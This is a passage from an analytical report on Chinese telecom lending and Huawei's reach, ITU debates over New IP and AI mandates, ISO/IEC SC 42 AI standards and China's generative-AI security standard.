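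Britain gave its operators more time but no comparable fund. In July 2020, after American sanctions had cut Huawei off from important chips, the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that this and earlier limits on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In October 2022 it sent 35 companies legal notices that made the order binding and set a deadline of December 2023 for the network core, the central part that routes traffic. BT, the former state monopoly, missed that deadline for a small part of its core.

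The British bill looks modest next to the American one, given that Britain has tens of millions of mobile customers and the American program mainly covers carriers with two million or fewer each. This is partly because the American program covers older networks as well as 5G. The deadlines probably mattered too. Operators replace radio equipment every several years anyway, so a seven-year deadline mostly changes which supplier they buy from next, while a one-year deadline makes them scrap equipment that still works.

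Other countries, including India, are still deciding whether to replace older Chinese telecom equipment. India's telecom ministry has been asking operators how much of it they have, according to Tomás (2026), in *India weighs rip-and-replace of legacy Chinese telecoms equipment*.

Sharma regards the American bill as proof that an established supplier is very expensive to replace. It is, but lock-in depends as much on the buyer's finances as on the equipment. Rich countries have been able to pay, while Ethiopia, which needed more time to repay the first loan for its network, would struggle to buy a second network without outside credit.

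### What the sellers gained

Huawei and ZTE gained market share. Huawei accounts for as much as 70 percent of Africa's telecom networks, according to Carter and Carter in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. Its equipment is generally good and up to 30 percent cheaper than its competitors', partly because of state subsidies and cheap loans. Carter and Carter found that populous countries, poorer countries and countries already receiving Chinese aid were the most likely to get Huawei projects. After controlling for those factors, they found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get them.

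Repeat business followed in Ethiopia, and elsewhere Huawei expanded from networks into data centers and software for governments. *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy May Give Beijing 'Coercive Leverage'* (Xi, 2021) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 70 such deals in 41 countries. The sales also helped fund the research behind Huawei's 5G patents.

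China may also have gained diplomatic support, but that is much harder to establish. Borrowers often vote with China at the United Nations. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council rejected a debate on abuses in Xinjiang by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The East-West Center (2023) discusses this result in connection with economic ties to China. Five of the eight countries that received the most in Carter and Carter's data on Huawei projects had seats on the council, and all five (Indonesia, Uzbekistan, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Bolivia) voted against the debate.

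This is only a correlation. Cuba, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates voted the same way, and many governments oppose outside scrutiny of human rights because they could face it next. Poverty is another possible cause. *China's Influence at the United Nations* (Garcia-Herrero, Storella and Weil, 2024) found income to be a key determinant of whether a country votes with China, and poorer countries are also more likely to buy from Huawei.

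Studies that try to isolate the effect of Chinese loans on countries' political alignment with China reach conflicting results. Durif, Monnier and Di Meglio (2024), in *Chinese official lending, infrastructure development and bilateral political alignment*, estimate that Chinese loans made African countries vote with China less in the UN General Assembly from 2000 to 2020, while trade and investment made them vote with it more. An earlier study they cite, by Raess and colleagues, found that commercial loans brought countries' positions closer to China's.

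China may lend more to governments that already support it, so Durif and colleagues compare votes with the lending they predict from each country's Chinese debt as a share of its economy, rather than with actual lending. This method requires that existing debt affect votes only through new loans. But they also suppose that heavy debt can itself turn a government against China, so their negative result is weak evidence.

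China's broader infrastructure program, the Belt and Road Initiative, also shows no lasting effect. *Blame It on China?* (2025), which covers UN votes from 1980 to 2024, finds only a brief move toward China's positions in 2013. Participating countries stayed closer to China than other countries did, but they did not keep moving closer. All of these studies cover Chinese finance in general, of which telecom loans are a small part.

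### Do buyers adopt the seller's rules?

According to *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (Carrozza, 2025), official Chinese texts present the country's digital projects abroad as a way to promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state should control the internet within its borders.

Tugendhat and Voo ran the most direct test of whether Chinese loans lead countries to support Chinese standards. In 2019 and 2020, Huawei and other Chinese participants asked the ITU to study a new internet protocol, New IP. Two groups of African countries publicly supported the request in July 2020. In the 11 years of ITU working group records that Tugendhat and Voo studied, no African alliance had directly supported a Chinese proposal before. They found very little relationship between loans and support. Most countries with Chinese technology loans did not sign, including Ethiopia,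 the largest borrower. They think it more likely that some African governments liked the proposal for their own reasons, including a preference for a body where each state has one vote over one that Western companies dominate.

This simple comparison of two lists covers one statement on one proposal, and a government can support China without signing anything. But the expectation that borrowers follow their lender matched the evidence poorly in a case where Chinese companies had a lot at stake.

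Carter and Carter studied how Huawei projects affected internet repression in the buying countries. They used data on 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, and country experts' ratings of how much each government filters the internet, shuts it down, monitors social media and arrests people for what they post. They estimated what would have happened in each country without Huawei by using countries that had not bought from it and matching the buyer's record before the purchase. In autocracies, Huawei projects increased filtering, shutdowns and monitoring by 20 to 25 percent of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and arrests by about 10 percent. They found no clear effect in democracies.

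This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although a government that was already planning a crackdown might have bought the equipment for that purpose. Other kinds of Chinese aid, Chinese weapons sales and the general spread of internet access had no such effect, which suggests that something about Huawei's projects matters. The data omit major projects, however. The biggest recipient in them is Indonesia, with $391 million, so they must leave out the $800 million that Huawei lent Ethiopia in 2013, and they exclude ZTE altogether. Carter and Carter argue that missing projects make the effect look smaller than it is, which holds if the missing countries resemble the recorded ones.

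The effect, if real, concerns what governments do with equipment, and none of these studies tests whether buyers copy Chinese laws or technical rules. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. When its president set up a unit that gathered citizens' confidential data, prosecutors raided the presidential offices and the unit closed. Uganda's government used Huawei's technology, and help from Huawei's engineers, to track an opposition leader. But in 2010, five years before the Chinese ambassador handed over Huawei's camera system for the capital, it had already passed a law allowing it to monitor private communications.

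## Votes at the International Telecommunication Union

New IP, the plan to redesign the internet that two groups of African countries supported in 2020, was submitted to the ITU. Each of the ITU's 194 member states has one vote, so Ethiopia's vote counts as much as America's. If Chinese loans and equipment can win support for Chinese technical rules, the ITU is the most likely place for it to happen.

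### How the ITU approves a standard

The ITU's members meet every four years at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest policy-making body, according to the ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026). They elect the secretary-general, approve the budget and revise the resolutions that decide what the staff work on. *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), by the Internet Society, a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, explains that most proposals come from regional groups of countries. Africa's 54 states can therefore back a joint proposal with more than a quarter of the votes. Companies and nonprofits attend as observers.

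Companies have more influence in the study groups, which write the standards. Each group covers a field, such as security or multimedia. A company that pays for membership can submit drafts, supply the editor and argue its case at meetings. Engineers from companies and research institutes do most of the drafting.

The ITU calls its finished standards "recommendations." A draft can become one by two routes, and most technical drafts take the quicker one. Once a study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU posts it online for four weeks. If no member raises a point of substance, the draft becomes a recommendation. If one does, the group revises the text and posts it for another three weeks, or takes it to its next meeting, where it fails if more than one government objects.

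Drafts that affect regulation or policy go through a slower approval process. Governments get at least three months to reply to a consultation, and 70 percent of the replies must favor going ahead. A single government can still block the draft at the meeting that follows.

So one vote per state does not mean majority rule. A hundred friendly governments could not push a controversial recommendation past an American objection. But a dull technical draft can pass because few people read it, and many Western companies no longer send anyone to do so.

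ITU Recommendations are voluntary, but developing countries have more reason than rich ones to make them binding. The texts are free to download, while ISO charges for most of its standards, and they come from a UN agency in which these countries have a vote. The ITU also trains officials to use them. Western commentators often say that developing countries routinely turn ITU texts into national rules, but they seldom give a count.

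### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked the ITU's standards sector to start work on New IP.

The current Internet Protocol (IP) puts the sender's and receiver's addresses on each packet of data, and routers pass the packet toward the receiver. The protocol does not guarantee when the packet will arrive, or that it will arrive at all. Huawei's engineers argued that this was good enough for web pages but not for remote surgery, factory robots or holographic calls. They wanted senders to be able to attach a deadline to a packet, which routers would have to meet. Addresses would vary in length, so that a tiny sensor could use a short one, and networks with different kinds of addresses, such as satellite systems, could connect directly. The network itself would check who had sent a packet.

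The proposal stated these aims but included little that an engineer could have built. In October 2020 the technical office of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, noted that no complete public description of New IP existed.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) replied to the ITU in March 2020. It saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described, and it warned that a parallel effort would damage interoperability. IETF engineers were already working on guaranteed delivery times.

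Other critics cared more about who would be in charge. At the IETF, anyone can join the discussion, and network operators decide for themselves whether to use the result. Moving the internet's basic design to the ITU would have given governments the final decision. The *Financial Times* also reported that month that New IP would include a command that let a central point in the network cut off traffic to or from a given address. Engineers have proposed similar commands as a defense against floods of junk traffic, and Huawei said it had built no means of control into the design. Still, a government could silence someone with a network that verifies every sender and can cut any of them off.

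The African support made no difference, because the study groups needed consensus and the United States and European countries opposed the proposal. It had stalled by the end of the year, and the ITU never opened work on it under that name.

Even with the ITU's approval, New IP would have been hard to deploy. A country that adopted it alone would have needed equipment to translate between its network and everyone else's, much as WAPI laptops would have been unable to connect outside China. IPv6, the last new version of the Internet Protocol, dates from the 1990s and had the IETF's full support, yet the ITU still has a resolution promoting its adoption.

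The argument over who designs the internet's protocols has continued. According to USCIB, an American business association, American negotiators blocked ambitious changes to the ITU's resolution on IP-based networks at the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest. For the 2026 conference, the Internet Society was again preparing to oppose network models that would centralize control over routing and addressing in the ITU.

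### Standards for cameras

The surveillance specifications got further. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported on leaked ITU drafts from ZTE, China Telecom, the camera maker Dahua and others. The drafts covered facial recognition and video monitoring in cities and vehicles.

The facial recognition draft set out what a system should record about each face, including race, skin color, face shape, birthmarks and scars. It also described uses such as police checks on people in public places, attendance checks at work, and matching faces against a blacklist. Human rights lawyers objected especially to these descriptions, arguing that listing uses for a technology amounts to recommending them, and that engineers were therefore making policy.

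Some texts of this kind became recommendations, including one from 2015 on "intelligent" visual surveillance, meaning cameras whose software analyzes what they film, and one from June 2019 on smart street lights, which a city can fit with cameras. Specifications like these normally take the quick route, where silence counts as agreement. American and European companies had little reason to attend and object, since they decided elsewhere how their own cameras would work.

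Nobody seems to have documented a country writing one of these texts into its law or a tender. The *Financial Times* noted that developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, which is a reason to expect such cases. Many governments bought Chinese surveillance systems, and Carter and Carter's study of Huawei projects suggests that such purchases had consequences in autocracies. But a government can buy and misuse these systems without consulting an ITU recommendation.

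The camera industry had already settled these matters outside the ITU. Manufacturers mostly use specifications from ONVIF, an industry group that Axis, Bosch and Sony founded in 2008, to make their cameras work with other companies' software. Companies show that their facial recognition is accurate by submitting it to a test run by the US standards agency NIST. Chinese companies such as Yitu have entered the test and advertised their rankings, though no treaty or vote required them to. Buyers trusted the results, which gave the test more influence than a vote in Geneva could have.

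### The ITU's mandate on AI

The ITU's authority over AI rests mainly on a resolution that the United States helped write. In Bucharest, the members merged a draft by Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), with one submitted by European governments.

The ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) gives the organization two main tasks "within its mandate and core competencies". The ITU is to continue its work on AI related to telecoms, especially AI that makes networks more efficient, and to encourage networks on which people can deploy AI. The resolution does not mention safety, security, regulation or ethics. It acknowledges that others are developing standards and principles for AI, including UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the joint committee of ISO and the IEC.

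Within those limits, the ITU has done a lot of work on AI. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished drafts. Most of the work listed would be familiar to people at a phone company. One study group works on predicting the quality of phone calls, another on managing 5G networks, and a third on compressing images with neural networks.

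A few items come closer to safety. The security group is working on threats to AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and on ways to establish an agent's identity. Another group has a new standard on metrics for monitoring AI systems. A third is drafting a benchmark for generative AI in telecom, which could test how well a model runs a network but would not test whether it can break into one or help someone make a pathogen.

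Some members have wanted to go further. *New Res (AI)*, a joint proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the region's group of governments, called for ITU standards "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness", but only in telecoms. A delegate with a China Telecom address led it, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran. The resolution on AI standards that ITU members adopted in New Delhi in 2024 also concerns AI in support of telecoms.

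Poorer members have mostly asked for help with using AI. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes how Egypt won consensus for a resolution that directs the ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training. Egypt did this by addressing the concerns of regional groups and individual countries, which is how most ITU texts pass.

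### Geneva in July

The ITU also runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva, which drew more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries in 2025. The summit combines a trade fair, a conference and training courses, and it adopts no binding rules. In July 2026 it took place directly after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate process that the UN General Assembly created and the ITU helps run. Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026) covered both events.

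At the summit, Chinese officials presented open models as a development tool for poorer countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as one of several meetings that season where the US and China moved further apart. The summit gives China an audience of officials from nearly every developing country, but the ITU's study groups still have to agree on any standard.

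### The American proposal in Doha

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI and that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence", according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). By the time the Plenipotentiary Conference opened in Doha, Qatar, on November 9, the United States had put both points into a proposal to rewrite Resolution 214.

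According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on CircleID, the American text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The United States was asking members to ban this work, which the 2022 resolution does not address.

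Five other proposals on the resolution came from the African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Vietnam together. Rutkowski, who wanted to keep the existing resolution, calls all five modest. India is often China's rival in Asia and has its own ambitions in AI, so their joint text is hard to dismiss as a Chinese project, but it also can't contain anything India dislikes.

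The conference ended on November 27 with agreement on a set of priorities. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists those on AI. Members agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills.

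The exact wording was not public in late November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the adopted resolutions, on the closing day but let only authorized users open them. The published summary uses the term AI, so the change of name probably failed. It is harder to tell whether any part of the American ban survived. The summary lists no work on governance or ethics, which is equally consistent with a partial American success and with a resolution that changed little.

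### The telecom treaty and the secretary-general

Governments in Doha also disagreed about the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border communications services. When a 2012 conference in Dubai revised the treaty, some governments wanted it to cover internet matters. Eighty-nine states signed the revised version, while 55, including the United States and most European countries, declined.

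Two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries submitted an amendment on how the ITU reviews the treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened negotiations or ended the reviews. In the Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), the European Union opposed both a new treaty conference and any substantive revision. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no changes to the ITU's Constitution and Convention, on the grounds that members could adjust policy more easily through resolutions.

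The ITU's closing announcement left out how the conference resolved these disputes. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. The African amendment fits Tugendhat and Voo's suggestion that some African governments prefer to settle internet questions where they have a vote. China did not create that preference but benefits from it when making proposals like New IP.

The election was much less contentious. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second four-year term as secretary-general with 164 of the 173 votes cast, Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The governments that re-elected her had just received a proposal from Washington to restrict the ITU's work on AI.

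Diplomats value the post, but its holder has limited power over standards. Bogdan-Martin's predecessor, Houlin Zhao of China, led the ITU from 2015 to 2022, and New IP failed during his tenure.

### Can the ITU reach safety evaluation?

The ITU will almost certainly not set safety norms for advanced AI models in the next few years. Its rules would let a member propose a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or hides its intentions from its developers. But its mandate ties its AI work to telecoms, and the governments that could widen that mandate are far from agreement. The EU supports a role for the ITU in AI only "within its mandate", and the Internet Society wants the ITU to keep its AI studies within its technical remit and coordinate them with work elsewhere. A test with a pass mark would also have policy implications, so it would fall under the ITU's slower approval process,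 where one government can block it.

The ITU would struggle to write safety tests for advanced AI models even if its members agreed to do it. Its study groups consist largely of telecom engineers and regulators, while the people who know how to test these models work for AI companies, research groups and government institutes. Tests of dangerous abilities also go out of date as models improve, often within months, and testers keep some of the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. ITU standards take years to write and are free for anyone to read, so they are poorly suited to such tests.

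The ITU could set standards for security and interoperability, and in one area, agent identity, these could matter for safety. AI agents from different companies need a way to check whose agent they are dealing with before they do business, and both sides have to use the same format. That makes agent identity a compatibility standard, so countries would have a practical reason to follow the ITU's text if it became the common one. But the ITU has competitors, including the IETF, which companies have usually preferred for anything that runs over the internet.

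The ITU may do more to shape safety rules through its training courses. Officials from 33 countries attended the first session of its AI governance course in October 2025, and the ITU has since taught it in Africa, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Participants draft five-year plans for governing AI in their own countries. Some may later write their countries' AI laws and draw on the examples they were taught. The American proposal to prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance appears broad enough that it would have ended the course.

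## The ISO and IEC committee on AI, and China's national standards

While ITU members argue over whether the ITU should work on AI governance at all, an ISO and IEC subcommittee called SC 42 has published about forty AI standards and reports, several of them on risk. JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, created SC 42 (formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) at a meeting in Vladivostok, Russia, in 2017.

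The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States at ISO, runs SC 42's secretariat, which circulates drafts, organizes ballots and keeps records. The chair, Wael William Diab, is also American, and ISO lists him in the post until the end of 2027. China hosted the first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, when Diab was a senior director at Huawei. The chair therefore counts as American by nationality, but in 2018 would have counted as Chinese by employer.

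Countries join ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 as participating members, which must vote and contribute to the work, or as observers. In an early presentation, the committee listed 14 observers and 22 participating members, all rich countries except China, India and Russia. By September 2025 it had 26 observers and 49 participating members, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). About a third of the member countries were developing nations, and more than 800 experts were involved.

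### From proposal to published standard

A full international standard normally goes through five stages:

1. Proposal. A country submits an outline and nominates an editor. Over twelve weeks, two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise experts.
2. Working draft. Experts in a working group write the text. Countries appoint them, but they speak for themselves.
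3. Committee draft. Countries send comments until the committee reaches consensus, which at ISO means that no important party keeps up its opposition. It does not mean unanimity.
4. Draft international standard. Every national body can vote, including those outside the committee. Two thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.
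5. Final draft. The same thresholds apply again, though the committee can skip this ballot if the previous one went well.

Microsoft's file format for Office documents, the usual example of a de facto standard, failed such a ballot in September 2007. It passed after revisions, with 75 percent of JTC 1's participating members in favor and 14 percent of all voting countries against, according to Quality Digest.

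A committee can instead publish a technical specification when a subject is still changing quickly. This takes a single ballot at the end, in which two thirds of the participating members that vote must approve.

China has one vote in SC 42, the same as Luxembourg. If all 49 participating members vote, a draft needs 33 votes to pass, so 17 members can block it. Sending many experts helps only earlier, while the working group is writing the draft. Under ISO/IEC rules, persistently inactive experts lose their place in the group, and their country can't reappoint them to it for a year.

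### What the management standards require

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that came out in December 2023. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025), its drafters followed the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard that is among both organizations' best sellers. ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how a company should decide which security measures it needs, check that they work and fix them when they don't, but it doesn't specify how strong those measures must be.

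ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for AI. An organization must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and consider their effects on individuals and society. It must also compare its precautions with the standard's list of 38 and justify any it leaves out, then audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organization meets the standard. Cloud providers, AI developers and other companies have sought certificates, and Anthropic got one in January 2025. SC 42 has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors.

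ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is a guide to managing AI risk. It adapts ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000, in which an organization identifies its risks, analyzes how likely and how serious they are, decides which need action, and keeps monitoring them. Its annexes list goals that AI can threaten, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and sources of risk, such as poor training data or a high degree of automation. It contains only recommendations, with no requirements that an organization could fail to meet.

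Neither standard includes a test that a model must pass, a list of abilities it must not have, or a condition for releasing it. Under Clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an organization sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assesses its systems in a way that gives consistent results, and keeps records.

Suppose two companies each discover that their chatbot can guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent. One company's criteria rule out releasing such a model, while the other's allow it as long as users accept the terms of service. An auditor would look for the criteria, the assessment and the approval of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The auditor might press the second company about the effects on society, but the clause sets no limit that the company has broken, so both companies could keep their certificates.

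No published SC 42 standard sets a threshold for danger, with a specified test, number and consequence. Such a threshold might bar a developer from releasing a model if students who use it get measurably further toward making a nerve agent than students with only a search engine.

There are good reasons for leaving the number out. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a bank's credit scoring as well as a chatbot, and no single limit would suit both. A limit on what advanced models may do could be out of date by the time the last ballot closed. Customers and courts can still hold a company to criteria it has written down, and 75 countries that disagree about how much risk is acceptable can agree that companies should assess it. But because the standard sets no limit, a country can adopt it without accepting anyone else's idea of what is safe.

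### Testing standards without pass marks

SC 42 comes closer to safety evaluation in its ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI. It set up the series in October 2024 and gave the work to a joint group with JTC 1's software engineering committee. The group's leaders from both committees are British.

Part 2, an overview, appeared first. ISO (2025) published it as a technical specification in November 2025, after an eight-week ballot that summer, and sells it for 159 Swiss francs. The overview applies ISO's existing software testing standards to AI, with testers choosing methods based on the risks of the particular system. Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

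Two later parts deal with generative AI more directly. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails. Work on it began in April 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. The planned text defines terms and explains how to choose targets and attack methods and how to run the exercise, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's page of the same title.

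Part 8 covers systems that take a written prompt and return text. Its scope treats safety as one aspect of quality and includes red teaming and ways of interpreting the results. ISO lists it as an approved project for which a working group has prepared a draft. Singapore proposed it, building on tools its government had already developed for domestic AI testing, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. The aim is to make test results reproducible and comparable.

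These are what the World Bank calls measurement standards, so countries that followed Part 8 would still have to decide which results were good enough.

The committee's planning is also slow for this field. In its 2025 business plan, testing machine learning systems that keep learning after release is five or more years away. The group on computational methods, led by a Chinese convenor, lists a "potential AGI related topic" for the same period. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

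Organizations that test AI can take part in SC 42 as liaisons, which can send experts, comment on drafts and propose projects but can't vote. In October 2024 SC 42 approved a liaison with MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. ISO also lists the OECD, UNESCO and the consumer federation Consumers International as liaisons. It does not list the international network of government institutes that test advanced models, so the institutes' staff would have to join through their national standards bodies.

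### How many seats China has

*Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, provides the longest count of participation, with more than two decades of data on ISO and the IEC.

China held 21 ISO secretariats and working group convenorships in 1998 and 373 in 2023. It passed Japan, France and Britain within a few years to rank third. It was a participating member of 465 ISO committees two decades ago and of 763 by 2024, more than any major Western country. China already belonged to most IEC committees, but it leads fewer of them than Germany or the United States. It held 15 IEC secretariats in 2024, up from 6 in 2012, while Germany held 38 and the United States 27.

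The OECD countries, most of them rich democracies, still held 84 percent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Countries outside both China and the OECD held 4.5 percent, which leaves China with 11 to 12 percent. India had 24 ISO posts and no IEC secretariats in 2024, although it publishes more scientific papers than any country except China and the United States.

The center also compared posts with patents and scientific papers. European countries hold more posts than their output would predict, and China holds fewer. The center acknowledges that subsidies may inflate China's patent and paper counts, so China's shortfall could be smaller than it looks. The center found no sign yet that anyone had captured either organization. It also notes that the data classify experts by country, not by employer. A single multinational could pay for the delegates of several countries without the data showing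 it.

China's position in SC 42, one of hundreds of committees, is weaker than its total across them suggests. The table below uses the officers in the committee's 2025 business plan and the project editors in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). Editors have the most influence on the wording because they decide how to turn comments into text.

| Country | Officer posts, September 2025 | Editors reappointed, October 2024 |
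| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 | 2 |
| Ireland | 4 | 0 |
| Japan | 3 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 4 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 0 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 3 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Canada | 0 | 2 |
| Other countries | 5 | 4 |

The table lists only the editors whose terms came up for renewal at that meeting, so it doesn't cover every project. The one Chinese officer leads the group on computational methods.

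### Whether the seats became text

By December 2025, Chinese experts had led 6 published SC 42 documents and were leading 5 more in development, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is an office that European institutions fund to follow Chinese standards work. The 6 documents were 15 percent of what SC 42 had published, and the 5 projects were 8 percent of those under way. China had just over 100 registered experts, at most 13 percent of the committee's total, so China's share of project leadership was roughly in line with its share of experts.

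Most of these documents have little to do with safety. One is an overview of machine learning hardware, another surveys computational approaches to AI, and others cover data quality, knowledge engineering and how to measure a classifier's accuracy. The exception is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on how people can take control of an automated system and hand control back. It is useful for a factory robot, but it sets no limit on an AI system's capabilities.

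The October 2024 resolutions, from a meeting in Versailles, cover a Chinese proposal for a standard format for describing machine learning models, with a Chinese editor. The United States and Britain objected, and seven countries abstained, including France, South Korea and Brazil. The proposal went to a ballot anyway and became a project.

The other resolutions from that meeting make this look less like a Chinese victory over Western opposition. The committee sent six proposals for new standards or specifications to a ballot. The United States objected to the Chinese proposal and all three from India, while Britain objected to the Chinese proposal, two of the Indian ones and one from South Korea. Only Japan's met no objection. American and British delegates may have thought the committee had too many projects, since Britain also opposed extra time for two existing ones.

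Singapore, which was still an observer in the early membership list, started Part 8 of the testing series. Its proposal may end up dealing more directly with AI safety than anything China has published through SC 42. Singapore's working test tools and experience mattered more than a large delegation.

### China's mirror committee

National standards bodies decide their positions in "mirror committees" at home. China's mirror of SC 42 belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, and an institute under the industry ministry runs it. The committee had 602 member companies and 27 working groups by mid-2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). By December, China's plans for AI included 344 national and industry standards, up from 280 in July.

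The mirror committee wants to turn Chinese standards into international ones and to adopt international standards faster in China. A 2021 national strategy set a target of aligning 85 percent of Chinese standards with international ones, but the United States Studies Centre points out that this could mean exporting Chinese texts or importing foreign ones.

For AI, China's adoption of international standards is easier to document than the reverse. By July 2025 the mirror committee's international group had adopted two SC 42 standards, one on terminology and one on management systems. The Chinese management systems standard is a translation of ISO/IEC 42001. SESEC's reports on the two 2025 meetings don't identify any Chinese national standard on AI that ISO later adopted, although Chinese editors may well have drawn on work they had done at home.

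Some Chinese standards adapt ISO standards. China's national standard on AI risk management, GB/T 46347-2025, follows the process in ISO/IEC 23894 but adds a scoring system. It grades organizations on six abilities, such as assessing and monitoring risk, from "initial" to "optimization", according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). The main sources of risk it considers are discrimination, biased data, breaches of privacy, deepfakes and "information cocoons", meaning feeds that show people only what they already like. The standard is voluntary, but pilot assessments are planned in finance, defense and other industries, and SESEC expects Chinese customers to start asking foreign suppliers for a grade.

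China also leads an SC 42 project, ISO/IEC TS 25568, on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, some of the project's contributors from Alibaba Cloud proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to reuse the ISO document's framework, but an Alibaba Cloud expert said its technical specifications were unlikely to apply directly in China. The changes would be too large for the Chinese standard to count as a modified version of the ISO text. Many Chinese experts at the meeting wanted to publish the national standard before ISO finished its own document.

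Chinese drafters therefore expected China to need a different text from the international one they were helping to write. This suggests they don't see the ISO project as a way to export China's own rules. They may also know that rules written for China would not get two thirds of the votes.

The mirror committee is also preparing nine guidance documents on AI agents, which could have more effect abroad. They cover how agents identify themselves, find each other and call outside tools. Experts at the December meeting said these could become national standards, possibly mandatory ones. A mandatory Chinese format would put foreign suppliers in the position laptop makers faced over WAPI. Chinese companies seem aware of the drawbacks of separate Chinese standards. At a meeting in April 2026 they discussed their difficulty meeting standards overseas, and Alibaba reported on the IETF's work on agents.

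### What China tests before a chatbot goes public

China's best-known AI safety thresholds come from another committee, TC260, which handles cybersecurity and corresponds to ISO's information security committee. In February 2024, TC260 published TC260-003, on the security of generative AI services. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the same approach and came into force in November 2025.

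The standard is formally voluntary, but officials expect security assessments to follow it. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass such an assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Several hundred services have registered. The rules don't cover a model that someone in another country downloads and runs there.

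The standard lists 31 risks in five categories:

| Category | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
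| Unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate answers from a medical service |

The rule described earlier, which makes developers reject a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is bad, is only the first step. In TC260-003, human reviewers must also check at least 4,000 items from the training data as a whole and find at least 96 percent acceptable. The finished service then faces two more tests:

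- Answers. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, draws at least 1,000 at random, and needs acceptable answers to 90 percent.
- Refusals. The service must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample that it should answer, which includes questions on China's political system, history and culture.

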